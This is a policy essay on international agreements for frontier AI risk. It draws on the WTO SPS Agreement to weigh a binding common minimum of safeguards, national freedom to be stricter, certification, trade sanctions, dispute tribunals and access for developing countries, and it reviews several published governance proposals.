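The claim that each state may choose its own level of AI risk would be hard to defend if states already had a legal duty to control that risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they do. Their concern is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They reason as follows:

1. Experts do not agree on the probability of extinction, but they generally agree that it is not zero.
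2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not delay preventive action merely because the science is uncertain.
3. Under the human right to life, states must take positive steps to protect people.
4. Read together, the principle and the right oblige states to regulate the development of AI.

The first step of the argument is weak on its own. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The respondents worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, so they knew the technology. But they were giving opinions about what could happen, and a probability above zero is a very low threshold. Under the SPS Agreement, theoretical uncertainty does not count as a risk. A duty to act on every non-zero chance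 of extinction would cover far too much, possibly including research that might prevent extinction. The argument also needs evidence that the risk is plausible, which a non-zero probability does not provide. Such evidence may exist for AI.

The second step is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the Appellate Body declined to decide the principle's legal status in EC–Hormones. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion gives Druzin and colleagues' argument some support, but it concerns environmental harm.

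The right to life may not require a state to protect people in other countries. Under the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, each state promises to secure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". A foreigner who might die in an epidemic abroad does not obviously qualify. In 2018 the committee that monitors the treaty took a broader view, saying that states must also control activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people elsewhere. Its view is influential but not binding, and China has never ratified the treaty.

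This difficulty matters less for extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer state's own people, to whom it certainly owes the duty. Protecting them properly would protect foreigners too. The difficulty is more serious for a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals in one foreign country and harmed nobody at home.

It therefore seems plausible that states have some duty to act, even if Druzin and colleagues overstate how firmly the law supports it. Such a duty would prevent a state from claiming that it may ignore the risk altogether, but few governments claim this. The United States could answer that it already works with developers on testing and can use existing laws against harmful uses, and that the right to life does not require anything stricter. A duty to regulate does not settle whether a state may accept a 1 per cent chance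 of catastrophe or only a 0.01 per cent chance. Unless states agree on a limit or a common minimum of safeguards, each government will in practice interpret the duty for itself, influenced by the same incentives that lead it to accept too much risk.

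## A common minimum with freedom to be stricter

The SPS Agreement needs no common minimum of safety because a country can stop foreign food it distrusts at the border. Border checks cannot stop an AI system from attacking hospitals over the internet, so an agreement on frontier AI would need a common minimum that also binds the country where the danger starts. Every country could still be free to set stricter rules, and the agreement could borrow several provisions from the SPS Agreement.

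### Five rules, copied or reversed

If a group of states negotiated such an agreement, its first rule would set a minimum level of safety for risks that cross borders, such as engineered epidemics, cyberattacks on foreign infrastructure and loss of human control. The rule would not cover harms that stay mostly within one country, such as those from biased hiring software. By contrast, the SPS Agreement's definition of the level of protection, in Annex A(5), sets no minimum.

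The negotiators would have to consider the total risk from all developers. If each of five states kept its chance of causing a global catastrophe to 0.1 per cent, everyone would face a risk of about 0.5 per cent. To hold the total to 0.1 per cent, each state would have to stay at about 0.02 per cent. Since nobody can measure such probabilities yet, the minimum would probably be a list of safeguards. These might include tests before release, protection against theft of the model, prompt warnings to other countries after an incident, and a regulator with the power to stop a project.

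The second rule, freedom to be stricter, copies Article 3.3. A state could forbid its own companies to do things the minimum allows, and it could keep out a foreign model that meets the minimum. The SPS conditions on import bans could also apply, to deter protectionism. But only the minimum would protect a country from a catastrophe that begins abroad, so cautious states would need to negotiate hard for a strict one.

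The third rule is a duty to assess risk. Article 5.1 places this duty on a country that restricts a product, whereas the AI agreement would place it on a country that permits a dangerous activity. The agreement would also drop the words "within the territory", so that the assessment included deaths abroad. In an invented example, releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people, 40,000 of them in the developer's country. Medical research with the model would save 50 lives, 10 of them in that country. An assessment of the developer's country alone would favour release, with 10 lives saved against 4 expected deaths, but a worldwide assessment would not, because 50 lives would be saved against 100 expected deaths.

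Outsiders would have to review this assessment, but copying the SPS case law for that review would be a mistake. Since EC–Hormones, that case law has let governments rely on a respectable minority of scientists, which helps cautious governments. Under the same test, a permissive government could approve a release because a few qualified scientists thought it safe, even if most of their colleagues disagreed. The agreement should instead require the permissive state to answer serious warnings, including those from a minority. The agreement could not demand proof of safety, because nobody could supply it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023, cites a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

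The fourth rule, equivalence between national regimes, copies Article 4. One state might license developers while another relies on inspections and liability for damage. Each would have to recognise the other's system if it met the minimum, and the state seeking recognition would have to prove that its system met it.

The last rule is a sanction under which states in the agreement would exclude AI products from any country that fell below the minimum. The SPS Agreement also lets a country refuse products, but Articles 2.2 and 5.6 tie the refusal to the danger the import poses. Under the AI agreement, states would refuse even a harmless diagnostic system to pressure a government that permits dangerous projects. The sanction would remove an important protection for exporters, and states could easily abuse it without a fair procedure for deciding who has fallen below the minimum.

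### Proposals that come close

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a July policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, comes closest to this combination of a minimum and national freedom. He proposes three layers:

- a narrow binding core for two dangers: that humans lose control of the most powerful systems, and that people use such systems for biological, cyber or military attacks;
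- voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared tests, common formats for incident reports and mutual recognition of assessments;
- national discretion over everything else, including deployment, online content, data and industrial policy.

The binding core would apply only to a system that was trained using at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) and has also demonstrated abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. This computing range is 10 to 100 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

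The condition about ability has two weaknesses. First, a company that matched a rival's dangerous model a year later would not exceed the state of the art, even though its model would be just as dangerous. Second, a developer has to train and run a model before anyone can see what it can do, and the OpenAI model that breached Australia's Medicare site was still unreleased. An absolute condition, such as whether a model can substantially help a novice make a pathogen, would solve only the first problem.

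Stauffacher takes his structure from bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their orderly failure. Regulators identify them by combining numerical thresholds with judgment, much as Stauffacher combines computing power with ability. Governments left most other banking rules to each country.

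The comparison is a good argument for keeping the core narrow but a weaker one for making it binding. The Basel Committee, which wrote many of the bank standards, cannot make law, and governments apply its standards through their own legislation. A collapsing bank also does much of its damage at home, which gives its government a strong reason to supervise it.

The negotiators would need some principle for deciding what belongs in the core. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examined nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

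- cross-border externalities;
- regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest;
- uneven governance capacity, since some states lack the experts to regulate AI;
- interoperability, the need for national systems to work together.

The paper found strong benefits from international governance in five areas: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (records of where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, which collaborated on the paper, concludes in its own summary that governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

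Only two of the four factors support a binding minimum. Externalities justify one because one country exposes another to harm. Arbitrage strengthens the case because a state that tightens its rules alone may lose the developer to another country, and United Nations University warns of a regulatory race to the bottom. A shortage of experts is better addressed with assistance, and incompatible systems with common technical formats. Content provenance could therefore benefit a lot from cooperation without belonging in the core.

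Scholefield and her co-authors propose a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only while they satisfied auditors. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models, would set the threshold and examine each model during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Other auditors would check the company's security and safety culture, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would need the United States and China as members.

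This treaty puts the duty to investigate on the permissive side, as the adapted SPS rule would. But Scholefield and colleagues do not say how much risk is unacceptable, so the institutes would have to make the choice that the SPS Agreement leaves to each government. Scholefield and colleagues cite one example of a stated level, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the probability of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate this from decades of reactor data, but the AI institutes have nothing comparable. They would probably need a published scale that describes risk in words, like Australia's for plant pests.

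Researchers also disagree widely about where oversight should begin. The proposals in the review set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and Stauffacher's range extends to 10²⁷ FLOP, a million times the smallest of these.

An older proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), relied much more on trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its laws met minimum standards and its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that incorporated AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, so governments would not need the political will to punish each offender. Groups of countries could also set stricter standards than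 the global ones.

Trager and colleagues modelled this partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 to 76 per cent between 2012 and 2022. This suggests that pressure on whole countries can change their laws, though it does not show that money laundering has fallen, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

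They hoped that a global summit would start the process and that states would agree on the structure within six months. Governments held AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France but did not create the organisation. Instead, several set up safety institutes that cooperate on testing. The American and British institutes made the first agreement to do so in April 2024, and Singapore and Canada later made agreements with Britain, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the dialogue first met in July 2026. None of these arrangements bars a country from a market for having weak AI rules.

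Some experts have also become wary of trade restrictions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Trager's co-authors in 2023, later co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an expert report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The report calls for a framework centred on the UN and criticises export controls for making countries less willing to cooperate.

Military AI would be a gap in most agreements of this kind. Trager and colleagues left it out because they expected slower progress there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that national AI frameworks frequently exempt defence and national security. If an international minimum had the same exemption, a government could avoid the minimum by moving a project to its defence ministry. Ideally, the conditional treaty would cover military models too,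 but the major powers would then find it harder to accept.

### Lessons from the SPS record

Codex adopted its hormone standards by a margin of only four votes, and the losing side never accepted them as legitimate. A vote that close on an AI minimum would cause more trouble. A country that dislikes a Codex standard can depart from it with a good risk assessment, but a developer state could not lawfully go below the AI minimum and might leave the agreement. If the rules required consensus instead, any developer state could block a minimum that restricted its companies.

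A small group could agree faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates standards from one such group, the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack also thought that a few major players could begin and others could join later. To combine speed with legitimacy, the group could adopt provisional standards that would become permanent only if a majority of all members and a majority of developer states approved them.

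WTO members have made few equivalence decisions, and certification might work better. Under the SPS Agreement, each importing country judges each exporting country separately. Thirty countries assessing one another would need 870 assessments, while a central body would need 30. The central body would still need reliable evidence. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that test results are hard to compare across borders and that laboratories' safety evaluations rarely use compatible methods. It also says that models now change weekly, so an annual certificate for a model would soon be out of date. Certifying a country's regulator avoids some of this problem, because the regulator's powers and staff change more slowly than the models it supervises.

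American duties on cheese and mustard did not end the hormone ban, and a developer state might also accept sanctions rather than comply with the minimum. In the earlier calculation, the invented state gained $0.44 trillion at the level of risk that was best for all countries and $1.00 trillion at the level it preferred. If exclusion from foreign markets cut its benefits by a fifth, it could still gain $0.64 trillion by choosing the level that then suited it best, so it would ignore the minimum. If exclusion cut its benefits by half, it would gain at most $0.25 trillion, less than the $0.44 trillion from complying. Compliance becomes the better choice when exclusion removes about a third of the benefits.

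Real governments don't calculate this precisely, but the example suggests that a few small markets could not restrain a large developer state. A broad coalition might, because most users of American AI live abroad. Even then, exclusion from those markets would not remove whatever military advantage the state expected from AI.

Delay would also be more dangerous than it was in the beef dispute, when both sides lost trade during the years of American retaliation. With frontier AI, other countries would still face the risk of a catastrophe while a developer state paid its penalties. Chip controls could take effect before a company trains a model, but they work only against a country that depends on imported chips.

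An excluded country might complain to the WTO that testing each product would restrict trade less than banning all its AI goods. Trager and colleagues thought the restrictions they proposed would probably pass the WTO's necessity test if they were effective and followed internationally agreed standards. That may be too confident, because product tests could protect consumers almost as well as a ban. The importing countries would then have to persuade a panel that they may use a ban to change what a foreign government permits at home. The Appellate Body cannot hear appeals, so neither side could count on a final ruling.

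The AI agreement would therefore need its own tribunal, and its members could promise to bring disputes about the minimum there. Judges could stay in office until their successors took office, so that no single government could empty the tribunal by blocking appointments, as happened to the WTO's Appellate Body. Countries outside the agreement could still bring disputes to the WTO.

### Pulling up the ladder

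States without frontier developers might object that a minimum would protect the companies that now lead. Those companies built their lead under few restrictions, while newcomers would have to pay for audits and security from the start. The leading companies' experts would also probably write most of the standards. Stauffacher expects most nations to reject a binding regime if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Pakistan expressed much the same fear when it warned about gatekeeping.

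The objection justifies applying the minimum to the leaders' existing models as well as to new ones, and it supports giving states without developers a real vote on the standards. It does not justify a lower standard for newcomers, because a pathogen designed with a newcomer's model would be just as deadly.

Stauffacher's main reply is that access to AI must be part of the same bargain. He compares this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined restrictions on nuclear weapons with a promise in Article IV to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers did not keep that promise properly, so he wants access to AI to be "real, funded, and early". He suggests three forms of it:

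- help for countries to adapt existing open models to their own languages, farms and clinics;
- regional computing centres, since no poor country could pay for frontier training alone;
- public funding for open models that any country can use, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

Donated computers would achieve little in a place without reliable electricity or engineers, so he would finance energy, internet connections, computing and training together.

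The SPS Agreement contains only a weak version of this bargain. Under Article 9, members agree to facilitate technical assistance, especially for developing countries. If a developing country needs substantial investment to meet an importer's requirements, the importer must "consider" helping. An AI agreement could make the promise firmer by withdrawing a developer state's certificate if the state did not deliver the computing time or money it had promised. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and benefit-sharing as the most promising incentives for states to join.

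But access can conflict with safety. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Developers should therefore release weights only for models that would not be dangerous without their safeguards. People in poorer countries could use more powerful models through supervised servers, but the supplier's government might cut them off, as the US administration tried to do to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A credible bargain would have to restrict such cutoffs.

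Even secure access to foreign models would not satisfy a country that wants to build its own. Adapting an open model may provide most of the practical benefits, as Stauffacher argues, but it leaves the country dependent on whoever trains the next model. Regional computing centres would resolve this part of the objection only if they were large enough to train frontier models. Those models would also have to meet the common minimum.
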